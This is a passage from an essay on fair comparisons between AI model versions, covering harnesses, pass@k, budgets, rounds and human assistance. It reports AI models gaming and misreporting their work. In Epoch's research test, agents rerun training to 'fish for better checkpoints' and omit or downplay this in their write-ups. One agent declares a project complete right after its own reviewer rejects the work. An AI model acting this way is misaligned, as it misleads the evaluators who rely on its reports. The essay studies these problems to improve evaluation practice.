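These numbers illustrate the problem but are weaker evidence of its size. Each configuration had only one run, and Seconds_0 cautions that differences of a few points might not appear again in a repeat. The parallel harness also changed the effort setting, so the 3.9-point difference may have little to do with sub-agents. One pseudonymous author ran the contest and wrote it up, and Claude helped with both the judging and the writing. Fable 5 ran some days after the others, and its wrap-up lasted about two hours instead of one. These limitations are much less likely to explain the 24-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

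The better harness also depended on the task, so "each model's best harness" can only be defined for a particular task. In a later contest, where the models had to repair the remaining faults in Fable 5's own engine, Fable 5 fixed half of the reachable faults in 103 minutes with the parallel harness and in 292 minutes with the default one.

### The kernel task and ARC-AGI-3

Most published comparisons lack at least one of the four scores. On the kernel task, Anthropic reports a best speedup of 399× for Claude Mythos Preview on the standard scaffold, 2.1 times Opus 4.6's 190×. The experimental scaffold had raised Opus 4.6's best speedup by a slightly larger factor, to 427×.

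The choice of scaffold matters most when someone uses the scores to date an achievement. On the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 fell just short of 200×, Anthropic's mark for eight hours of expert work, in February 2026, and Mythos Preview passed 300×, the forty-hour mark, in April. But on the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 had already passed the forty-hour mark in February. Anthropic took this to suggest that its tools were limiting an ability the model already had. That seems right, although luck plays a part in best runs. Anthropic's table has no experimental-scaffold result for Mythos Preview, so we can't yet compare the two models with each on its best scaffold.

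On ARC-AGI-3 the harness made an even larger difference. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's company designed. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and applies *compaction*, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize published the two scores together.

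The 62.7% comes from maximum effort and the 99.9% from high effort, so the two scores are not quite comparable. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of 36 points. At low effort, the gap was 80 points. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the Adapter at every effort level, so effort made little difference there, although raising it more than tripled Astra's score on the other harness.

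OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was puzzled that Sol did so badly on small puzzles after finishing the video game Pokémon FireRed. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

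OpenAI argues that comparisons should use such settings because its models train with them and its products use them. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface, and that only a shared interface allows a consistent comparison between companies. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm that the effect is large. OpenAI has the better argument for someone who wants to know what the model can do in use. A shared interface is formally equal for all companies, but a model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, which is sensible.

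Scores that aren't labelled with their test conditions soon get mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and acknowledges that TNW had published it too. Astra's score came from the Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement between successive models. The comparison lacks a score for Sol with the Adapter. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't be used there, because it comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a different, semi-private set.

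### How much harness choice matters across models

Starace's study aimed to measure how large the effect is in general. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and used 139 questions from the two easier of the three levels of GAIA, a collection of questions that require a model to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. The study tested five models in each of three harnesses, with three attempts per question. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The simplest harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts and a third reviews the work. The last harness has the model write a full plan without tools and then follow it from a fresh prompt.

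The largest effect was on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of 28 points. Those scores leave out many runs, mostly in the two structured harnesses, that were broken by an error in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting the broken runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, which is still large, but it is too harsh to assume that all of them would have failed. Leaving them out is fair only if they would have gone about as well as the rest, which is doubtful if the error occurred more often on questions that needed a lot of web browsing.

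The tools differed as well. ReAct had a web browser where the other harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the tools may account for part of the 28-point difference. Only the two structured harnesses had identical tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 75.2% with one and 86.0% with the other, and Starace's design makes it possible to attribute that 11-point difference to how the work was organised. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only about 6 points between its best and worst harnesses.

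The choice of harness and the treatment of crashed runs can change which model ranks higher. In Starace's figures for the harder questions, Gemini is about 13 points ahead of Opus 4.7 with ReAct, but Opus 4.7 is about 9 points ahead with Planner-Actor-Rater. If the crashed runs count as failures, Opus 4.7 drops to about 70% with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini leads with both harnesses.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this held for the easier questions once the broken runs were excluded, with the gap between the best and worst harness shrinking from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 3 for Opus 4.7. But Opus had the largest gap of the three on the harder questions, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem. However, Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which absolute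 scores shifted with the harness but the order of the models stayed stable. None of the five GAIA models is the direct successor of another, so Starace's results show how far a harness can move a score but not how often it would reverse the order of two successive versions.

The easiest safeguard is to run the test on at least one alternative harness, as Starace recommends. If the gain from the earlier to the later model is about the same on both harnesses, the tester can state it with more confidence. If the gain is 9 points on one and 4 on the other, the accurate result is 4 to 9 points, depending on the harness.

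### A record that a stranger could use

Someone who wants to repeat a comparison needs the model names, the prompt, and a record of the default settings, patches and broken runs. Testers most often forget to write down the last three.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact name requested, the model that each response reports, and the date of each run |
| Settings | Effort, temperature and output limit, including any left at their defaults |
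| Instructions | The full system prompt and every message that the harness sends automatically |
| Tools | Their versions, the search service, and whether the web was live or archived |
| Harness | The code at an exact version, with any local patches |
| Memory | What the harness keeps between steps, and when it deletes or condenses the history |
| Budget | The limits, and what each attempt used |
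| Failures | Every crashed, blocked or restarted run, and the rule for scoring it |
| Results | The complete logs and finished outputs, including the bad ones |

Evaluators should set the rule for broken runs, like the scoring rule, before the first run. Starace reported results both with and without the broken runs, so readers can see how much excluding them changes the results.

Small projects can meet most of this standard. Starace published the code and configuration files and listed every departure from the registered plan. Seconds_0 published the prompt, recorded checksums of the finished engines and kept a log of incidents. When an account ran out of credit about 48 minutes into the original Opus runs, Seconds_0 restarted them with the full time and kept the spoiled versions. Anthropic gives much less detail about the kernel task. It doesn't identify the kernel or explain what the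 experimental scaffold did, so nobody outside the company can check the 427× figure.

A good way to test the record is to give it to a colleague who took no part in the work and ask them to make one new attempt with the earlier model. The published version should include the answers to any questions they have to ask.

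## Counting attempts, rounds and budget

Two models can run with identical settings in the same harness and still get unequal chances. A tester might retry the earlier model until it succeeds and try the later one only once, or give the later one ten times as many tokens. Extra attempts or tokens can raise a score even when the model is no better, so a fair comparison has to count them.

Suppose that an earlier model completes a task in 20% of its attempts and a later model in 50%. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

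1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt and (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. Five attempts give the earlier model a 67% chance of at least one success, while a single attempt gives the later model 50%. Anyone who compared those two figures would rank the models the wrong way round. With five attempts each, the figures are 67% and 97%.

The formula applies to one task at a time. An average success rate of 20% over many tasks could mean that the model has a 20% chance of solving each one, in which case five attempts raise the score to 67%. It could also mean that the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts don't raise the score. The tester therefore has to estimate the chance for each task separately, apply the formula, and then average the results.

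### Estimating pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any of them works, but that gives a bare yes or no for each task. It is better to make more attempts than k and use them all. If c out of n attempts succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k failed attempts. The formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2021 for HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

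A cybersecurity test supplies real numbers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. For five attempts, the estimate is

1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 92%

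Putting p = 0.3 into the simpler formula gives only 83%. That formula's answer is too low on average, because overestimating p raises it by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The estimator above is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would be correct. It is still imprecise when the sample is small. One more success in the ten attempts would have given 98%, and one fewer would have given 78%.

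Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness only when there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate five solutions and keep one that passes, but someone who gets five different answers to a medical question is hardly better off than someone who asked once. It therefore makes sense to report pass@1, the ordinary success rate, alongside pass@k for any larger k.

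### Showing the best of several

When attempts are scored instead of marked pass or fail, publishing the best of n attempts is equivalent to retrying. The table shows how much the best score typically exceeds the model's true average if scores are normally distributed.

| Attempts | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
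| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If a model's drawings average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten will score about 65. Compared with a single drawing by an equally good predecessor, that looks like 15 points of progress. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so even a couple of attempts give an advantage worth reporting. Speedups often have a long upper tail, so the best speedup can be much further above the average than the table suggests.

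In the simulated network attack, comparing one model's average with another's best run would hide or exaggerate the difference between them. At a limit of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Opus 4.6's best run in AISI's earlier study also reached 22, so comparing that run with Mythos Preview's average would show no difference. Comparing Opus 4.6's average with Mythos Preview's best run, which completed all 32 steps, would show a gap of 16 steps instead of 6.

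Epoch AI found a version of this problem within single attempts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Both struggled and began to repeat almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

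Once Epoch excluded the improvements that came from rerunning, Fable 5's technique showed no gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of the original paper's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar clock times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. A reader of only the agents' own reports would have got a very different impression, and counting attempts from the outside would not have corrected it, since each model had officially made one attempt.

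Epoch did not get a clean comparison from newer models either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the paper, and it based its method on a partial copy of the paper's technique. Epoch thinks its lead over Sol mostly reflects memory.

Reporting fixed-budget results separately from other results avoids some of this confusion. On FrontierMath Erdős, another of Epoch's mathematics tests, Astra solved two problems within the fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The fixed-budget result is the one to compare with an earlier model's result on the same budget, though the total of five better reflects what people have got the model to do so far.

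### Why a round is not another attempt

A fresh attempt starts from nothing, whereas a round starts from whatever the previous round left behind. The roughly 2,000 sessions that went into Anthropic's C compiler were rounds in this sense, because each built on code from earlier sessions. The formula for independent attempts does not apply to rounds. If h₁ is the chance of success in the first round, h₂ the chance in the second when the first has failed, and so on, then

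chance of success within k rounds = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

Good feedback raises the chance of success in later rounds. A failed test can show a model exactly which line to repair, so its chances over three rounds might be 20%, 50% and 70%. It would then succeed within three rounds 88% of the time, against 49% for three fresh attempts at 20% each. But a model can also settle on a bad approach in the first round and only refine it in later rounds. If its chances are 50%, 20% and 5%, it succeeds within three rounds 62% of the time, against 88% for three fresh attempts at 50% each.

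Drawings seem to follow the second pattern. The developer Simon Willison has for years asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG code, and he normally takes the first answer. In *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser (2025) let models look at their drawings and revise them, with each model deciding when to stop. Every model used the same browser to turn its code into a picture, which removed one possible difference between them. Most kept the composition of their first drawing and adjusted the details. Claude Opus 4.1 improved its drawing over four rounds by adding a chain and correcting the pelican's proportions. GPT-5-Codex started with a jumble of stacked pelican parts, and after five rounds its drawing was more elaborate but still a jumble. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and rearranged both the bird and the bicycle.

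Glaser published one sequence per model and judged the pictures by eye, so the results are weak evidence of which model draws best. The pattern is more believable, because Willison recalls in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* that a similar trial of his own produced surprisingly little improvement. Someone who wants a better pelican might do well to generate several fresh drawings before asking for revisions.

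More rounds can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, asked four models to improve their work over 12 turns on 50 problems each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas. With one type of feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's code passed the tests 90% of the time on the first turn. The pass rates of the stronger models often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. The set-up was unusually harsh because, from the second turn on, a model saw only its previous output and a request such as "Improve it", without the original problem or any indication of whether its code had passed. It could easily rewrite working code into code that failed the tests. A programmer who stops when the tests pass would avoid most of this damage.

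In mathematics, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 6.9% on the first turn to 40.5% on the twelfth, averaged over the different types of feedback. When the request was to explain each step in more detail, it reached about 82%. By then the model had solved 46 of the 50 problems at least once. The same set of conversations gives 40.5% if the tester counts the last answer, or 92% if the tester counts any correct answer along the way, so the tester has to fix this part of the scoring rule in advance.

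Scores that a model gives itself are a poor guide to whether the rounds are working. In an informal trial described in *First Impressions of Claude Fable 5*, the blogger promptedbyeric had the model research and revise an essay on reducing deaths from war. The model's score for its own essay rose from 49 to 91 out of 100 over ten rounds. The blogger then asked for a score from a hostile reviewer's point of view, and the same essay got 69. Some of the 42-point rise presumably reflected real improvement, since the first draft cited no sources and the last cited more than thirty. But the scores cannot show how much the essay improved, because the model awarded them under a rubric it was trying to satisfy.

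Even with a fixed total budget, evaluators must choose between attempts and rounds. AISI distinguishes serial allocation, which makes one run longer, from parallel allocation, which adds more runs. A hundred million tokens could be used for one long attempt at the simulated network attack or ten attempts of ten million each. No model that AISI tested finished the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so all ten shorter attempts would almost certainly have failed. For a short task on which a model sometimes starts badly, ten attempts would probably be the better use of the tokens.

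### When the number of rounds is the result

People often describe progress by saying that a task used to take ten rounds and now takes two. Counting rounds can be more informative than comparing finished products, because both models may eventually produce something acceptable. The count requires the same stopping rule and the same feedback for both models.

Glaser's drawing test had no stopping rule. Each model stopped when it judged its own drawing good enough, so the number of rounds may have little to do with how well it draws. GPT-5 took five rounds and GPT-5.1 took three, but this isn't clear evidence of greater efficiency, because GPT-5.1's bicycle was still broken at low effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 took six rounds without a dramatic improvement.

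Agents stop early on much larger projects too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 for calls to the model, and asked them to answer research questions from unpublished papers. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the work again. The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Human reviewers rejected both papers. Spending less than a predecessor indicates efficiency only if the work is at least as good.

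Some testers tell the model to carry on when it stops early. On PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can train other models, the published entry for GPT-5.5 carries a note that someone manually prompted the agent each time it stopped before the time limit. A predecessor that stopped and was not prompted to continue would have had less working time under the same official limit. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tests agents on a model-training task using software that resends the opening instruction when a model gets stuck. That message is part of the harness, so it does not spoil the comparison.

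A usable stopping rule ends an attempt when the work passes a fixed check or when the attempt reaches a cap that the tester set beforehand. After each failure, both models should get feedback produced in the same way, such as a list of the tests that failed. Even then, the rounds may differ in size. If the later model uses five times as many tokens per round, finishing in two rounds instead of ten saves no tokens.

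The cap creates a further problem, because an attempt that reaches it has no final count. If a model has not finished after ten rounds, the tester knows only that it needed more than ten. It might have finished in the eleventh or never. Statisticians call such a value *censored*. Here is an invented example with five attempts for each model and a cap of ten rounds:

| Model | Rounds needed | Finished | Median |
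|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 6, 9, >10, >10, >10 | 2 of 5 | More than 10 |
| Later | 2, 2, 3, 4, >10 | 4 of 5 | 3 |

Leaving out the unfinished attempts gives averages of 7.5 rounds for the earlier model and 2.75 for the later one, and hides the earlier model's three failures. Counting every unfinished attempt as 10 rounds gives 9 and 4.2, but treats each failure as a success in the tenth round. Both methods usually make the weaker model look better than it is. Finding the median requires no such guess, because the tester only has to know that the middle attempt exceeded the cap. A good report of this result would state that the later model finished four of five attempts within ten rounds, with a median of three, and the earlier model finished two of five, with a median above ten.

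A single attempt by each model can show that the earlier one had not finished after ten rounds and the later one finished in two, but not that the later model is five times as efficient. Because the earlier model had not finished, the true ratio could be larger, and a second attempt could easily change both counts.

Server crashes need different treatment from failures by the model. If a server fails during the fourth round for reasons unrelated to the work, the attempt shows only that the model needed more than three rounds. The tester can restart the attempt, or include it in the success rates for rounds one to three and leave it out of the later ones. If the model announces it has finished when the check still fails, the attempt counts as a failure. It also counts as a failure if the model fills its context with irrelevant text and loses track of the task, provided the harness is supposed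 to cope with long tasks. Treating these failures like server crashes would overstate the model's success rate.

### Equal attempts, tokens, money or time

There are several ways to give two models the same budget, and equality in one unit usually means inequality in the others.

| What both models get | Question it helps to answer | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of attempts | Which model succeeds more often per try? | How long each model works in an attempt |
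| The same number of tokens | Which model does more with a given amount of output? | How much text a token holds, and what it costs |
| The same amount of money | Which model is better value? | Discounts and price changes |
| The same clock time | Which model gets more done by a deadline? | The speed of the servers and tools |

Giving each model the same number of attempts favours a model that works longer on each one. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with the earlier model in the example above and $5 with the later one. If attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, which is $5 for the earlier model, at 20%, and $10 for the later one, at 50%. The later model is more capable per attempt, but the earlier one is cheaper per success if checking the failures costs nothing. If a person has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the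 later model is much cheaper per success, because it needs two attempts on average rather than five.

The size of a token can change between model versions, although tokens seem a more precise unit than attempts. Anthropic introduced a new *tokenizer*, the component that divides text into tokens, with Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 5 also uses it. Willison counted the tokens in several documents with the old and new tokenizers. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights in English took 2,356 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 on Sonnet 5, or 1.42 times as many. The factor was 1.33 for Spanish and about 1.27 for a long Python file, but only 1.01 for Mandarin. A limit of a million tokens therefore holds about 30% less English text on the newer model, and almost the same amount of Mandarin. Testers working in different languages could disagree about the newer version's efficiency for this reason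 alone.

The change also affects cost. Sonnet 5's standard price per token was the same as Sonnet 4.6's, so the same English text cost about 42% more. Until the end of August 2026, however, Anthropic discounted Sonnet 5 by a third, which made the text about 5% cheaper than with Sonnet 4.6. Someone who repeated a July comparison in September with the same dollar limit would have given Sonnet 5 a third fewer tokens, though the model was the same. Money is still the best unit for a business choosing between models. A tester who records the tokens used can recalculate the cost when prices change.

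In the simulated network attack, the same number of tokens cost much more for one model than for another. Opus 4.6's best run used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around ten hours, according to *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026). Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so a 100-million-token run would cost around $400 if the mix of cheap and expensive tokens was similar, and $80 would buy only about 20 million tokens. No model had finished the attack on fewer than 30 million, so Mythos Preview probably would not have finished any of its three complete runs on an $80 budget. It might still complete more steps than Opus 4.6.

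Clock time matters to anyone with a deadline, but much of it has nothing to do with the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running code and other tools took between 54% and 73% of the time for every model. On a slower test machine, a model could run fewer experiments in the same time. The smallest of three Qwen models generated text faster than the others, but it used that speed to take more, shorter steps, so counting steps would not have been a good substitute for measuring time.

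A short time limit can make a difference in speed look like a difference in quality. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. With the original time limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. Raising the limits by up to 32 times closed most of the gap. Testing only at the original limits would have made Terminus-2 look unable to solve tasks that it could solve with more time.

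A model can use less than its limit, whatever the unit. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows 131,072 tokens for a direct answer to a mathematics or programming problem and multiplies this for methods that make several calls to the model. Because a method may stop early, the paper reports the tokens used and the cost in dollars beside the accuracy. For two model versions, a table showing the limit, each version's median use and how many of its attempts reached the limit is enough to show whether the limit held either version back.

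### Plotting score against budget

No single budget is right for every purpose, so the best solution is to report the score at several. This gives a curve for each model, with score plotted against budget (usually on a logarithmic scale).

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the token budget, because their curves of score against budget can cross. For example, an earlier model might score 30 points with a million tokens and gain 5 with each doubling, while a later model scores 20 and gains 10. The earlier model would lead at one million tokens, the two would tie at 40 points with four million, and the later model would lead by 60 to 50 with 16 million. A tester who used only one of these budgets would report an accurate result but could reach the opposite conclusion from a tester who used another.

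Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models. The agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed quality, starting from 3,290 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
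| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |

Sonnet 5 was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but finished 87 behind. Opus 4.8 ran for an extra day, but Sonnet 5 had improved by only 15 steps in its second day, so more time would probably not have kept it ahead. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 grew from 35 steps after 24 hours to 194 at the end, but it is harder to interpret because Fable 5 ran three times as long. These figures are also each model's best results, so they benefit from luck and the number of runs. Prime Intellect publishes the 24-hour figures and the running times, so readers can at least see that the models ran for different lengths of time.

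In 2024, METR found that whether AI agents or human experts scored higher on a set of AI research tasks depended on how much time they had. The best agent scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agent. Someone who tested only at two hours could have concluded that AI had already overtaken human experts.

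AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated network attack. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Scores also rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

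Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. In later results, Mythos Preview averaged 22 with 100 million. The tenfold increase in tokens therefore added about six steps for Opus 4.6, and changing to the newer model added about six more. Comparing Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens with Mythos Preview at 100 million would have attributed all twelve steps to the model, although about half came from the larger budget. If Opus 4.6 continued to improve at the same rate, it would need about a billion tokens to average 22 steps, but nobody has shown that the improvement would continue.

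Different parts of a curve can be based on different numbers of attempts. AISI ran Opus 4.5 fifteen times up to 10 million tokens but five times up to 100 million, so a jump at 10 million tokens could reflect which attempts continued. It tested GPT-4o no further than 10 million. The shaded bands on AISI's chart run from the worst attempt to the best, and such bands tend to be wider for models with more attempts, even if their results are equally consistent.

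Low token budgets can hide progress between versions. AISI limited its shorter cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which it calls relatively low. It notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, a change it dates to about November 2025. Before then, many models got stuck early, and extra tokens mostly just increased the cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 study from AISI and two universities, found a similar pattern outside cybersecurity. Newer generations usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

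The token budget can greatly change a model's measured capability. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that one recent model's time horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, which a curve of average scores would not show.

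More thinking can also lower a score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. Newer and larger models may behave differently, but this result is a good reason to measure the score at the largest budget rather than assume it is the highest.

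Anthropic's old hiring test for performance engineers shows how useful even a partial record of budgets can be. The task is to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Anthropic published it after Claude Opus 4.5 began to beat people who had two hours, and the repository lists these results, among others:

| Model | Time and harness | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
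| Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session in Claude Code | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in Anthropic's harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in Anthropic's harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An improved harness | 1,363 |

Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.5's two-hour result, but it had much more time, and Opus 4.5 overtook it when given longer. The improved harness cut another 124 cycles from Opus 4.5's count, more than the 92 it had saved with nine and a half extra hours. The list gives some times only as "many hours" and omits the number of attempts, so it cannot be used to plot proper curves. The comparison between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 is still convincing. Opus 4.5 did better in two hours than Opus 4 did in many, so equalising the time could only have widened the gap, unless Opus 4's result had worsened with the extra time.

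A small project can produce a useful curve of score against budget without many extra runs. The tester lets each attempt continue to the largest budget the project allows, saves the work at regular points (say 1, 3, 10 and 30 million tokens) and scores every saved version afterwards. The scores at the earlier points slightly understate what a model could do with those smaller budgets, because a model told it has 30 million tokens may use the first million to read and plan. One or two separate runs with the small limit will show whether that matters. If the later model's curve is still rising at the largest budget, its score there is a lower bound and should be labelled as one on the chart.

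## Measuring how much a human helped

A budget limits what a model may use, but not what a person adds while the model works. First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems, prohibits human mathematical input, according to Scientific American. When OpenAI published its solutions, it said it had run its model with limited human supervision. It said staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts and, after feedback from experts, asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also arranged a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they published the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

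Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set up First Proof, asked how anyone could judge how much of such work is human and how much is AI. Readers can't tell from the finished proofs, so they need a record of what people added. Measuring the size of the human contribution also requires runs without human help.

### What a person can add

Human help can range from clicking "approve" to writing part of the answer, so counting messages is a poor way to measure it. Recording what each message added is more useful.

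| Type of guidance | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to continue | Very little, if the person always agrees | Approving a command |
| Missing information | A fact the model lacked or had not found | A password, or the name of the right library |
| Diagnosis of an error | The place or cause of a fault | Pointing out that two coordinates are swapped |
| New tests | Feedback that every later round can use | A check for a case the model overlooked |
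| Choice among outputs | The benefit of several attempts, plus the person's judgment | Publishing the best of five drawings |
| Taking over | Part of the finished work | Writing a difficult function by hand |

Permission is the easiest type of help to dismiss, but a log should still record refusals separately from approvals. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026), which classifies AI systems for data analysis by how much people take part, does not count generic execution permissions as substantive participation. That is reasonable if the person approves everything. But someone who reads each command and refuses the bad ones is catching errors, and someone who tells the model to go on to the next task also tells it that the last one is finished.

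When a human supplies a missing fact, it matters whether the model could have found it itself. The model could not have guessed a password, so the password belongs in the task materials that both models get at the start. A human who names the right library halfway through a run, however, does part of the model's work. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, that a comparison of core capabilities has to fix how much additional information each system gets, because a hint reduces the remaining work. If the system under test includes the harness, a prompt that the harness builds is the system's own work, but a hint from outside is still an input.

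The tests that people wrote during Anthropic's C compiler project contributed more than their number suggests, because a new test keeps catching the same kind of fault in every later round, while a diagnosis helps fix only one fault.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often each type occurs. It used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code. The user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, wanted to take the next step personally in 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%. Changing the requirements is worse than giving a hint in a fixed-task comparison, because the two models are then no longer doing the same task.

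Claude also stops on its own, most often (35% of the time) to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user's answer is guidance, even though the model wrote all the options. A user who picks the best of three approaches at four points in a project has selected one of 81 possible paths, perhaps using knowledge that the model lacked.

The number of interventions also depends on who is using the model. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users also let Claude act without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. An experienced user will therefore tend to give fewer approvals and interrupt more often than a beginner, whichever model they are using.

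### What the operator learns

Some help never appears in a log. Someone who has tried a task with an earlier model knows what can go wrong in it, such as an ambiguous sentence in the instructions or a library that no longer works. When the next model comes out, that person writes a better prompt, often without noticing. The later model then needs fewer corrections, partly because of the person's experience with the task.

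In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image model, with at least ten tries each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts, and did not tell them which. DALL-E 3 users produced closer matches than DALL-E 2 users, and their prompts were 24% longer on average.

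A few weeks later, the researchers ran the prompts from the first two groups again, on both models. This table shows how much closer the pictures came to the target than DALL-E 2 users' prompts did on DALL-E 2. (The unit is a similarity score calculated by another AI model.)

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
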